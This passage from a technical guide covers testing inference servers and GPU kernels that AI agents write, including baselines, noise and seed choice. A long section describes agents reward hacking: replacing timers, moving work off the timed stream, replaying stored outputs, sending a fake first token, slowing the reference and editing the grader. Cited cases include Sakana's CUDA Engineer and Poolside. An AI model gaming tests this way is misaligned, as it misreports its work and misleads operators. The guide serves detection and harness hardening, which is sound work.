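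For large batches, arithmetic becomes the limit instead. Each token requires about 14.5 billion operations, so at 990 trillion operations per second, computing one token for each of roughly 300 requests takes as long as reading the weights. Arithmetic normally limits prefill too. An 8,192-token prompt takes at least 120 milliseconds in 16-bit arithmetic, unless the server has cached part of the prompt.

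In InferenceBench's decode test, the best agent's servers averaged 3.4 milliseconds per token. This is faster than is possible with 16-bit weights and one token per step, but it is plausible because these servers usually stored the weights in 8 bits and some also used speculative decoding. When a result is faster than that limit, the tester should find out which of these techniques explains it. If neither does, the timing or the server is faulty.

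### How the baseline makes the claim

InferenceBench, published in July 2026, shows how strongly a speedup depends on the baseline. Each agent had two hours, one H100 and internet access to build a server for Mistral-7B, using any engine or none. The four scenarios measured TTFT on prompts of about 8,000 tokens, TPOT on replies of about 8,000 tokens, requests per second with up to 64 in progress, and a mixture of the three. Fifteen agents attempted each scenario three times, for a total of 180 runs.

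Each scenario's score is the speedup over a minimal PyTorch server, and the overall score is the geometric mean across scenarios. The benchmark also includes standard engines with default settings, as well as several automatic searches. A search program with no language model had the same two hours to try different vLLM settings.

| Server | Overall | TTFT | TPOT | Requests per second | Mixture |
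|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| vLLM, default settings | 4.05 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best agent | 8.08 | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 |
| vLLM, best automatic search | 11.53 | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 |

The best agent's score can therefore be stated as 8.08 times plain PyTorch, 2.0 times default vLLM or 0.70 times a tuned vLLM. The first figure mostly reflects how poorly plain PyTorch works as a server, since installing vLLM gives a fourfold gain without further work. The third is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to use an agent, because tuning vLLM with a search takes little effort, and even random search scored 10.20.

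The overall score also doesn't show how poorly the agents did under high load, where the best agent's servers handled only 70% as many requests as default vLLM, and every agent's average was below those of both default vLLM and default SGLang. An operator with many users would have done better with the default settings.

Default vLLM isn't a perfect baseline either. It ran with 16-bit weights, while the agents and the search could quantize, so part of the twofold gain comes from quantization rather than better code. Baseline timings also need the same plausibility check as a candidate's. In the single-request test, vLLM took about 18 milliseconds per token, more than four times the bandwidth limit. Its throughput under load implies roughly 5 milliseconds per token with about 32 requests in progress. A lone request should not be slower than that, so something other than vLLM's normal decode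 speed probably affected the single-request result.

Failures also lower the averages. Of the 180 runs, 117 (65%) produced a server that passed the checks and received a speed score. Another 34 failed or did not complete the accuracy gate, 18 left no working server, and a review for prohibited shortcuts disqualified 11. Each of these 63 runs counted as 1×, as though the operator had gone back to plain PyTorch. The operator would more likely fall back on default vLLM, which scored higher overall than eight of the 15 agents.

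Many agents had found better servers than they submitted. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 7.77 instead of 3.89 if each run had been scored on the best valid server it measured. Most agents also explored little. vLLM was the final engine in 94% of runs, and the median run tried only one set of non-default settings. Instructions to change one thing at a time and reserve 15 minutes for a final check raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 2.25 to 8.61. Starting it from a working vLLM server had a similar effect. Much of the shortfall therefore came from a lack of discipline and reliability. With either change, the model still scored below the search.

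These agents date from April 2026. In ServerBench's October results, 13 of 33 servers scored higher than the stronger of vLLM and SGLang for the same model. That suggests progress, but the agents had eight hours instead of two and were scored differently. The baselines were also easier to beat in one respect, because Zhong and colleagues did not run an automatic search over the engines' other settings after choosing the best number of sessions for each engine and using recommended settings for SGLang.

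Even choosing between two respectable engines as the baseline can change how large an agent's improvement looks. On ServerBench's Gemma task, vLLM scored 0.61 and SGLang 0.16, so the best agent's score of 2.97 is 4.9 times vLLM's and about 19 times SGLang's.

Kamahori and colleagues give an unusually complete set of baselines for their Qwen3.5 server on AMD hardware:

| Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|
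| The simple PyTorch version that the agents started from | about 175 |
| SGLang, adapted to run on this hardware | about 3.3 |
| The same SGLang after further tuning | 2.33 |
| SGLang optimized by the same agents for the same 105 hours | 1.37 |

The second figure follows from their statement that tuning improved the working SGLang by 42%. The last row shows whether it is better to write a new server or improve an existing one, because both options received the same effort. A tester who can run only two baselines should use the server now in production and an established engine tuned with a comparable budget. Both should run at the candidate's precision and on its hardware.

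### How noise and workload choice mislead

Two machines of the same type can run at different speeds. Kamahori and colleagues found differences of about ±10% between their nodes. If the baseline runs on a node that is 10% slow and the candidate on one that is 10% fast, the candidate looks 22% faster (1.1/0.9) even if the code is identical. They measured gains in pairs, with both versions on the same node, so the node's speed cancels in the ratio. One of their optimizations, which merges small pieces of prefill into decode steps, gained 9.6%. Without pairing, a gain of that size would be hard to tell from a difference between nodes.

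Short tests can be biased as well as noisy. Zhong and colleagues rescored the first part of complete 1,800-second replays, so the server, the load and the sessions were the same. On average, the first 300 seconds gave scores 1.42 to 1.70 times the full result, depending on the task, and the first 900 seconds gave scores 1.04 to 1.21 times the full result. Repeating a 300-second test many times would reduce the noise but not this bias.

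The speedup from speculative decoding depends on the text used to measure it. One method drafts tokens by copying earlier text, which works well on code and badly on random words. For a draft length of seven, Zhong and colleagues estimated 2.64 tokens per step on real prompts and replies and 1.24 on synthetic ones. Claude Opus 5 had tested the method on random text, seen no benefit and left it out. When the researchers resumed its run and provided replies from the actual workload, it adopted the method. On two new seeds, the resulting server scored 1.13 and 1.31 times as high as a server from a run resumed without those replies.

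The most extreme example is a server that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the agent raised the load from 10 to 16 sessions and changed the scheduling, the score rose from 2.20 to 2.99 in a 900-second replay. The agent noticed signs of overload and saw that the two replays had used different seeds, which select the sessions, but it submitted the server anyway. The server scored 0.48 in the final 1,800-second replay, which used a new selection of sessions.

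Most of the drop came from missed latency limits. The share of token value that met them fell from 76.0% to 16.8%, while the total value, on time or late, fell by only about 27%. The sessions in the development replay were unusually easy. Zhong and colleagues examined 128 other seeds and found that the development replay had begun with fewer active streams of requests than about 96% of them, while the final replay was close to the median. This scan took 7.71 seconds on a CPU, so the agent could have discovered the problem before submitting. The longer replay can't explain a sixfold drop, because the average difference between 900 and 1,800 seconds was small.

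### How many repeats and which seeds

The tester should first estimate how much the result varies. For each seed, run the candidate and the baseline on the same node with the same requests, and take the logarithm of the ratio of their scores. If these logarithms have standard deviation s, the sample-size formula for paired accuracy tests carries over, with s² in place of the share of changed results. At the same error rates, detecting a true gain of δ (also a logarithm) takes about

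n ≈ 6.2 · s² / δ²

pairs. Zhong and colleagues' version comparisons show what this means in practice. One revision of Claude Sonnet 5.5's Gemma server improved the score by factors of 1.24, 1.02 and 1.05 on three seeds. The geometric mean is 1.10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 1.43, so the revision may have made the server slower. A revision of Opus 5's Qwen server gained 1.90, 1.67 and 1.44. Its interval is 1.18 to 2.34, so three pairs were enough to establish an improvement, though not its size.

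For the first server, s is about 0.105. Confirming a 10% gain would take about eight pairs of runs, plus one or two more pairs because the tester has to estimate s from so few runs. At half an hour per run, eight pairs occupy a node for eight hours.

Repeating measurements on the development seeds is not enough, because an agent tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose it tests 20 equally fast versions, and each measurement has a random error of 10%. The best of the 20 will look about 19% faster than average by chance. Only a measurement on seeds that weren't used to choose the version removes this bias.

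A sensible procedure for the final comparison is:

1. Fix the candidate, its load settings, the baseline and the latency limits before drawing the final seeds.
2. Draw at least five seeds that the agent has never used, or more if the formula requires it. Compare their prompt lengths and session counts with a large sample, and add a deliberately heavy one as a separate stress test.
3. Run both servers on the same node for each seed, alternating which goes first. Restart and warm up each server every time, so that neither benefits from prompts cached in an earlier run.
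4. Make the runs long enough that doubling their length no longer changes the average ratio noticeably.
5. Report every ratio, the geometric mean and its confidence interval. Claim a speedup only if the whole interval lies above 1, or above the smallest gain that would justify switching.

If the candidate fails and the agent revises it, the next comparison needs new seeds, since the old ones have influenced the design. The tester should also count the attempts, because a candidate that is no faster than the baseline has up to a 5% chance of passing each time. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one false success can reach 40%.

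## Agents that pass the tests without doing the work

Choosing the best of many versions exaggerates speed, and it can also favor faulty code. Suppose one version in 100 skips part of the computation in a way that the correctness check misses, and runs faster as a result. A version chosen at random has this fault 1% of the time. But if an agent tries 200 versions, the chance that at least one has it is

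1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

The agent then keeps the fastest version that passes, which is probably a faulty one. This can happen even if the agent is trying to write correct code. The more versions it tries against a fixed test, the more likely it is to end up with one that passes only because of a gap in that test.

An honest bug is a failed attempt at the computation, like the softmax kernel that fills empty places with zero. In reward hacking, the code gets its score through a weakness in the test. The two can be hard to distinguish. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) reports a measured speedup of 104.89 for the kernel that read leftover memory. The cause looks like an ordinary mistake, but the kernel passed only because Wafer's harness did not yet compare repeated runs.

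The tester should reject the candidate in either case, then rerun the improved test on everything the old one accepted. Signs of intent, such as a code comment that names the trick, are a reason to look more closely at the agent's other work.

### What the documented cases defeat

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores GPU kernels against hardware limits, rejected 589 submissions for reward hacking, or 14.5% of the total. Four kinds of exploit account for most of them:

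| Exploit | Kernels | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in a lower precision than the task requires | 259 | the task |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | the grader's own code |
| Moving work to a GPU stream that the timer doesn't cover | 100 | the clock |
| Saving outputs during the correctness check and replaying them during timing | 67 | the comparison |

A kernel can also pass the comparison without saving anything. GPU software often reuses memory that a program has just released. If the harness runs the reference first and then releases the memory holding its output, a kernel that requests memory and writes nothing to it may return the reference's output. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents this by keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is over. A harness can catch replayed outputs by changing the inputs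 between runs and checking the results of the timed runs too.

For larger pieces of code, the stored answer may be someone else's solution. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of the company's coding models suddenly topped a software benchmark without improving on others. The test environments contained each project's full version history, and the agent had found the reference solutions there. An agent that patches an open-source engine could do the same if a later version already contains the fix. Removing the later history and blocking network access prevents this, but Poolside also found other hacks, some of which it couldn't fix by changing the benchmark.

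An agent can inflate its measured speedup by hiding some of its own work from the timer or by slowing down the reference. Synchronizing the whole GPU catches work moved to another stream. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that slowed down the reference and recorded a speedup of 93,862x. Timing the reference in a separate process, which the candidate can't reach, prevents this.

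The client stops its time-to-first-token (TTFT) timer when the server's first text arrives, whether or not the model generated that text. In *InferenceBench*, two agents independently wrote servers that sent a meaningless piece of text before processing the prompt. The measured TTFT fell below 3 milliseconds on prompts of about 8,000 tokens, although prefill for an 8,192-token prompt takes at least 120 milliseconds in 16-bit arithmetic and about half that in 8-bit. The model still produced the rest of the reply, so an accuracy test could not expose the trick. A harness can guard against it by comparing TTFT with the minimum time the hardware needs for prefill and by checking that the first token is one the reference would also choose, allowing for near-ties.

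Whether a candidate has done the work depends on what the tester wants. A candidate that calls an existing library routine has failed a test of kernel writing, but it may suit an engineer who only needs a fast server. The engineer should still know about the library call, because the custom kernel submitted with it may never run. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit for speed only if the submitted kernel is observed running on the chip. The tester also has to set the rules for precision in advance by stating which number formats the candidate may use.

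Agents can also change the model. In a variant of InferenceBench with a shorter prompt, several agents served a third party's 8-bit version of the model under the original name. The researchers counted this as a violation. But the prompt allowed quantization and prohibited only a different architecture or a smaller distilled model, so the agents may not have broken any rule they were given. A list of permitted weight files with checksums would avoid this ambiguity. Comparing logits with the reference implementation's can also reveal a different model.

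Finally, an agent may change the grader. In the same variant, one run of Claude Opus 4.7 edited the harness to relax a check on prompt length and to supply a false accuracy baseline close to zero. Another run planted a file of requests with shorter replies. Neither change affected the final score, because the benchmark repeats the evaluation with its own files outside the agent's environment. The candidate needs to run in its own process, with the timer outside it, because code that shares a process with the grader can replace the timing functions in memory even if the grader's files are read-only.

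### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, Sakana AI presented a system in which language models wrote CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how the system translated PyTorch code into a working kernel, then improved the kernel over many rounds. In each round, the models saw up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and proposed new ones. Any incorrect kernel that passed the check could therefore become an example for later rounds.

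They reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks. For a few operations, they reported speedups of 50x or more. They also released more than 17,000 kernels, which they described as verified.

Outsiders soon examined the kernels and could not confirm the claimed speedups. By February 24, Sakana had acknowledged in a statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had used it in a number of cases to avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The newsletter Import AI (2025) commented that the system had in effect graded its own work.

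Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated". According to Techmeme's summary of the interview, Ha said that, based on preliminary results, the real gain was closer to 10% to 100% (speedups of 1.1x to 2x). The reported median of 1.52x is within that range, but the 50x speedups are far outside it. A few extreme results barely change a median, so a plausible median is not evidence that the largest speedups are real.

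Sakana later found that some of the tasks were also flawed. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x after they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had passed with false speedups of 50x to 120x, for example by leaving out operations that had no effect on the test's output.

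The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input settings and sets of initial weights. On it, the system's kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, the part of the computation that inference uses. That maximum is about a twentieth of the largest speedup originally claimed.

### The server that reported 6.4 nanoseconds per token

In InferenceBench's decode test, a single user requests replies of up to 8,192 tokens. A server written by GPT-5.3 Codex, at its medium reasoning setting, recorded 6.4 nanoseconds per token and 118 million tokens per second. It also passed the accuracy gate with 122 correct answers out of 500, the minimum required.

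The bandwidth bound rules out the result. An H100 can read about 21 kilobytes from its main memory in 6.4 nanoseconds. Reading the model's 16-bit weights takes 4.3 milliseconds, about 670,000 times as long.

The permitted techniques can't close that gap. With 4-bit weights, a decode step would still take 1.1 milliseconds. Even if speculative decoding then produced a whole 8,192-token reply in one step, the time per token would be

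1.1 ms / 8,192 ≈ 130 ns,

which is 20 times the reported figure.

TPOT excludes the wait for the first token. At 6.4 nanoseconds per token, 8,000 tokens arrive within about 50 microseconds, so the server must have had the reply ready before it sent the first token. A server that ran the model properly but held back the text until the end would also record a tiny TPOT, but the researchers concluded from the submitted code and the agent's transcript that this server had bypassed the full decoding work.

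A harness can detect both tricks by also measuring the time from the request to the last token. With 4-bit weights and no speculation, an 8,000-token reply needs about nine seconds.

The accuracy gate did not help because its requests differed from the timed ones. Random guessing on 500 ten-option questions gives about 50 correct answers, so the 122 came from something better than guessing, possibly the real model or stored text. Either way, a server can recognize a short multiple-choice question and handle it differently from a request for a long reply. The tester can make this harder by mixing accuracy questions into the timed traffic. The tester can also score a random sample of the timed replies with the reference, under teacher forcing, to check the work that was timed.

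The PyTorch baseline took 41 milliseconds per token, so the server's nominal speedup was about 6.4 million. If the benchmark had counted this speedup, the agent's overall score would have risen from 4.86 to about 134, far above the best agent's 8.08. A judge model caught the problem, and the run counted as a speedup of 1. An automatic comparison with the bandwidth bound would also have caught it, with almost no extra work.

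### Withheld inputs and static rules

InferenceBench draws its final requests with a seed that the agent never sees, so memorizing the development requests doesn't help. Withheld inputs also expose kernels that work only on the published test data, but they do little against tricks that work on any input, such as the fake first token. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark of programming problems where agents could easily store the test answers or edit the test files. Its held-out tests added little to what a model judge had already detected.

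Testing a kernel inside a real engine removes some of the artificial conditions that hacks exploit. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) inserts each kernel into the serving framework's normal code and measures TTFT, TPOT and the model's accuracy. This makes it much harder to hide work on another stream, because the next operation needs the result. This protection is weaker when the agent writes the whole server, because the agent then also controls what reaches the client.

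Static rules check the code before it runs. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* rejects candidates that contain no CUDA kernel, leave all the work to existing libraries or modify their inputs. A file can still contain a kernel that the program never uses, so *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) adds reachability analysis, which checks whether the program can reach the submitted kernel.

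Such rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they recognize only patterns somebody has written down. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes KernelGuard, which combines rules written by experts with checks for physically impossible speeds and a model judge. To stay up to date, KernelGuard adds a rule whenever the judge finds a new trick with high confidence. This keeps costs down in a competition that received about 5,700 submissions a day.

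KernelGuard was deployed during three AMD kernel competitions in which the evaluation code was public. Before deployment, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were identified as hacks, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterward. The drop is large and the submissions came from real participants, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in who took part or what they submitted may explain some of it. The counts also exclude any hacks that nobody recognized.

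### Model judges

A model judge reads the submitted code, and often the agent's transcript, and decides whether the work is genuine. InferenceBench used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this and had GPT-5.4 judge every run again. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82. Kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of runs on which the judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because most runs are honest. The benchmark removed 11 of 180 runs for violations, and two judges who each flagged 11 runs at random would agree on about 89% of all runs. A kappa of 0.82 then corresponds to 98% agreement, or about four disagreements. Most disagreements involved decode runs near the boundary between aggressive speculative decoding and cheating.

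Agreement between two language models doesn't rule out shared blind spots, so the researchers also labeled 50 runs by hand. The judge had flagged no honest runs and had missed one violation. That is a good result, but the detection rate is uncertain because it depends on how many of the 50 runs were violations. The judge caught 11 of 12 if the sample included all 11 removed runs, but five of six if it included only five of them.

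Shetty and Jain (2025) built a similar detector for GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real codebases. GPT-5 receives the tests, an expert's patch, the agent's patch and a set of criteria. It judges several times whether the agent's patch is a hack, and the majority verdict is used. On average, the detector classified 30% of attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests stopped only about 40% of the hacks. Many of the remaining hacks failed the requirement to reach 95% of the expert's speedup.

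Shetty and Jain refined the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. This helps reduce false alarms but doesn't estimate how many hacks the detector misses. The GSO leaderboard now shows a second score that penalizes detected hacks.

Judges are less reliable at finding numerical errors by reading code. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned three model-based checkers on balanced sets of 30 kernels each. The checkers were 82% accurate for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors, compared with 50% for guessing. They were used to decide which kernels to run first on a GPU. A judge can look for signs of cheating when a kernel is being considered for acceptance, but numerical tests are still needed to establish correctness.

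The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates from its model-based monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends inspecting high-scoring code by hand, even with every automated check in place. A tester who plans to deploy a single candidate would only have to inspect that candidate's code.

### Finding gaps by attacking the harness

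Instead of waiting for an agent to find a gap, a tester can search for one deliberately. Zhong, Segal and colleagues use three agents in a loop:

1. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the test to block the successful attack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

The hacker can read the test's source code. Fixes that apply to several tasks go into a shared pool. A relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, did all the attacking and repairing. The researchers then had stronger models attack the repaired harness without seeing the source code.

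On KernelBench, the success rate of these attacks fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The success rate of Gemini's attacks based on 15 publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to 0%.

These zeros show that the repairs blocked the attacks in the test set, including many that the weaker model had not written, but not that the harness is secure. Each model made only 49 attempts without hints, so the true success rate could still be about 6%. An agent that makes hundreds of attempts could succeed even if the rate were much lower.

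The attackers also had no chance to adapt, because the researchers collected the attacks once and scored the same kernels against every version of the harness. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12, so a kernel that faked a speedup of 3 would not have counted. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the experiment stopped after 14 rounds, although the measured success rate had been zero since the eighth.

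A harness can also bring the attack success rate to zero by rejecting every solution. On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by using a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never used the standard method of loading custom CUDA code, so the fixer was free to block that method, and the final harness rejected every honest solution. After a further repair relaxed two of the defenses, the harness accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and the attacks still failed. But the same relaxation, applied to the fifth-round harness, had raised the success rate of Gemini's unhinted attacks from 0% to 61%. After each repair, the tester should rerun both the known attacks and a varied set of honest solutions.

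The loop was less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but at least one of three attempts still succeeded on 30% of tasks. The share of honest solutions that passed also fell, from 76% to 65% with the repaired tests.

The structure of the benchmarks probably explains much of the difference. One harness grades all of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, so repairs found on one task protect the others. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, and some tasks can't be checked from inside the environment. For example, a test can't be used to distinguish securely overwriting a file from deleting it. A kernel harness is closer to KernelBench, while a test of a whole server, where the agent controls many programs and files, is closer to Terminal-Bench.

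### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The following rates come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's report on the results (2026).

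| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter when choosing an agent, but the rates don't transfer directly to inference code. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than gaming a correctness or speed test. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

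How often the judge flags runs also depends on the instructions. InferenceBench removed 6% of runs from its main test because of the judge's findings. The judge flagged six of Claude Opus 4.7's 12 runs with the shorter prompt, which no longer listed the kinds of optimization to try. Most of those six involved the third party's 8-bit weights.

A low rate of cheating adds up over repeated attempts. If an engineer ran an agent 20 times on the same optimization job and each run had an independent 4.1% chance of cheating, there would be a 57% chance that at least one run cheated. At a rate of 0.8%, that chance would be 15%. An engineer who keeps the fastest server that passes may well choose one that an agent produced by cheating.

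## Running the checks inside the agent's loop and deciding what to deploy

Agents can write inference code faster than anyone can check it. Databricks, a data and AI company, found this with Proteus, its system for generating GPU kernels. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, the company's own account from September 2026, Li, Khudia and Jin report that they had expected the search for fast kernels to be the hard part. Checking was the bottleneck instead, because each draft had to be tested on a real GPU, in isolation and more than once.

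A tester therefore can't run every check on every draft. They have to decide which checks to run first, which results the agent may see, and which inputs to save for the version that might be deployed.

### Cheap checks first

The table gives a workable order. The times are rough estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

| Check | Time | What the agent sees | What the tester withholds |
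|---|---|---|---|
| Build and static rules | seconds | every message | nothing |
| Kernels and layers | a minute | inputs, errors and their positions | other shapes and random seeds |
| Logits and greedy replies | minutes | mismatches and their logit gaps | other prompts |
| Sampler | minutes | expected and measured frequencies | other logits and settings |
| Server under load | half an hour | the traffic that caused each failure | other sessions |
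| Task accuracy | an hour | results on practice questions | the final questions |
| Speed against the baseline | hours | results on practice seeds | the final seeds |

A draft that fails one check goes back to the agent without going through the later ones. Suppose a kernel test takes one minute and rejects 30% of drafts, while a load test takes 30 minutes and rejects 50%. With the kernel test first, checking a draft takes 1 + 0.7 · 30 = 22 minutes on average. With the load test first, it takes 30 + 0.5 · 1 = 30.5 minutes. If the checks reject drafts independently, the average time is lowest when they run in increasing order of t/r, where t is the time a check takes and r is the share of drafts it rejects. A slow check can therefore belong near the front if it rejects nearly every draft.

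Proteus follows much the same order. It builds each kernel, applies static rules, compares the kernel with a reference, and times it only if it passes. It then times the fastest kernels again before starting the next round from them. AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* describes a similar loop that optimizes one attention kernel before testing it inside SGLang.

### What to show the agent

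An agent that learns only that its server failed has little information for finding the cause. Kamahori and colleagues gave VibeServe's agents a library of serving knowledge that links symptoms to likely causes. For example, "correct at batch size 1, wrong at larger batches" points to a masking error. The agent can match this symptom only if the harness reports which batch sizes produced wrong outputs.

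The same detail is harmful in the final test, because the agent can fix the reported case without fixing the fault. Suppose the withheld checks would pass any given faulty candidate 2% of the time. If the agent is told only "fail", its next attempt can't depend on anything else about the withheld inputs, so the chance of accepting a faulty candidate in ten attempts is at most 20%. If the harness reports the failing prompt, the agent can tailor the next version to it, and the 20% limit no longer holds. A tester who wants to reveal a failure can move the affected inputs to the practice set and draw new ones for the next attempt.

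Proteus keeps some tests hidden for this reason. One of its candidate kernels was fast at the input sizes in the visible tests but slow at others. Li and colleagues at Databricks also argue that the loop should rely only on measurements that the agent did not make.

VibeServe withholds less from the agent that writes the code, since that agent can read the accuracy checker. For the Qwen3.5 server, the speed evaluation used a held-out 20% of the workload.

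### Why old results expire

A passing result applies only to the version the harness tested. Some ServerBench agents fixed a fault and then reintroduced it in a later edit, so their earlier passes did not apply to the code they submitted.

The affected checks can extend well beyond the edited file. If an agent raises the largest batch from 64 to 128 requests, it changes one line in the scheduler and no kernel code. But the kernels now receive shapes that nobody has tested, so the kernel tests have to run again too. A rough guide is:

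- After a kernel edit, rerun the tests for that kernel and everything later in the table.
- After an edit to the sampler or a stop rule, rerun the sampler, load, accuracy and speed tests.
- After an edit to the scheduler or cache, rerun the load, accuracy and speed tests, plus the kernel tests if any shape has changed.
- After a change of compiler, driver, GPU type or weights, rerun everything.

Such a guide saves time during development, but it is reliable only if someone has predicted every dependency. Before acceptance, the tester should freeze the code, rebuild it on a clean machine and run the whole sequence once.

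### How VibeServe puts checking in the loop

VibeServe is the most complete published example of this kind of loop. Kamahori and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 with six case studies and later added the Qwen3.5 server in a revision of the paper. The user supplies the model weights, a reference implementation, an accuracy-checking script, a speed benchmark, and a description of the hardware. The agents normally start from an empty repository.

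An outer loop plans the work. Its agent, the orchestrator, reads the history of earlier attempts, chooses one task from a backlog and writes down the conditions for success. Three agents then carry out the task, each starting with a fresh context, meaning that it doesn't see the others' conversations:

1. The implementer writes or revises the server.
2. The accuracy judge runs the user's checker, tests the orchestrator's conditions, and reads the code for shortcuts such as stored replies. If anything fails, it sends the code back with feedback.
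3. The performance evaluator measures the speed of code that has passed, looks for bottlenecks and suggests what to try next.

If the implementer runs out of retries, the round fails. If the code passes, VibeServe commits it, and later rounds can build on it. The orchestrator can return to an earlier commit if a correct change makes the server slower.

The separation is meant to prevent an agent from relaxing its own standards to get a difficult optimization accepted. A judge with a fresh context avoids one source of bias, since it has not spent hours trying to make the change work. But Kamahori and colleagues overstate the benefit in the May post when they write that such a judge can't relax its standards this way. Except for the Qwen3.5 server, all three roles used the same coding tool, Codex CLI, so the judge may well share the implementer's blind spots.

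The judge did reject some fast code. In a rerun without the backlog, the best accepted server stayed at 1,554 tokens per second for eight rounds. During those rounds, two versions exceeded 4,300 tokens per second but failed the judge. A loop that selected only for speed would have recorded a nearly threefold gain from code that failed the checks.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge took 6.1 of the 25.0 hours of agent activity (24.3%), at about four minutes per call. The judge ran 90 times and the evaluator 60, which suggests that the judge rejected the code in about a third of its runs. The judge's share of the time was 20% to 30% in the other scenarios, except for the Qwen3.5 server, where it was 7.8%.

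Checking's share was low there even though the judge ran for 30.6 hours, longer than in any other scenario. Speed measurements took even longer because they involved starting the large model and waiting for a shared cluster. The evaluator also ran 325 times to the judge's 102, because parallel tasks triggered the two independently. These shares exclude the user's work writing the checker and the implementer's time on repairs.

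The result can only be as good as that checker, since Kamahori and colleagues leave full verification outside their scope. Their later tests with changed traffic show why this matters to an operator. The server for a hybrid model was about three times as fast as vLLM on its target workload of 20 simultaneous requests with 128-token replies, but it failed two tests that vLLM completed. With eight requests, it waited forever for a full batch. With 256-token replies, it ran out of cache space and finished none of the 20 requests.

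### What the single-agent comparison leaves open

To test whether separate roles helped, Kamahori and colleagues gave all three jobs to one long-running agent on the Llama-3.1-8B task. After 35 hours, its server reached 617 tokens per second, compared with about 10,000 for the full system after 25 hours. The single agent repeatedly skipped its own accuracy checks and benchmarks, and it kept making small changes instead of trying larger redesigns.

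Random variation probably can't explain a 16-fold gap. In three other scenarios, each repeated three times, the best and worst runs differed by less than a factor of two. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the independent judge, because the single agent also worked in one continuous context, whereas each role normally starts with a fresh one.

Another variant kept the separate roles but had no library of serving knowledge. It reached only 1,100 tokens per second, which suggests that a judge alone isn't enough to make the code fast.

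Speed also doesn't measure whether the judge improves correctness. The single agent had skipped its accuracy checks, so its server might have been faulty as well as slow. A more direct experiment would change only whether the judge can see the implementer's conversation, repeat each version several times, and count the faults in the final servers with a separate set of tests.

### Testing the harness with planted faults

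A tester can measure how good the harness is by giving it code that is known to be wrong. Software testers call this mutation testing. The procedure is:

1. Start with an implementation that passes every check, such as an established engine.
2. Plant one fault and confirm that it changes the server's behavior on at least one permitted request.
3. Run the full harness and record which checks fail.
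4. Remove the fault and repeat with the next one.
5. Run the original implementation several times to count false rejects.

The faults should resemble real ones, and somebody other than the harness's author should choose them. The bug histories of vLLM and SGLang are a good source. Planting the same fault at several levels of severity also helps, since a check that detects a badly damaged cache may miss one wrong block.

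The following three faults are invented. The server in the example processes attention in blocks of 64 tokens and stores its prefix cache in blocks of 16.

- **Mask error.** During decode, attention ignores the newest token whenever the context length is one more than a multiple of 64.
- **Wrong top-p cut-off.** The sampler drops the token that brings the total probability up to p, although it should keep it.
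- **Cache reused across users.** The prefix cache looks up each block by its own 16 tokens and ignores the text before them.

The results in the table are also invented, but they follow from how each check works.

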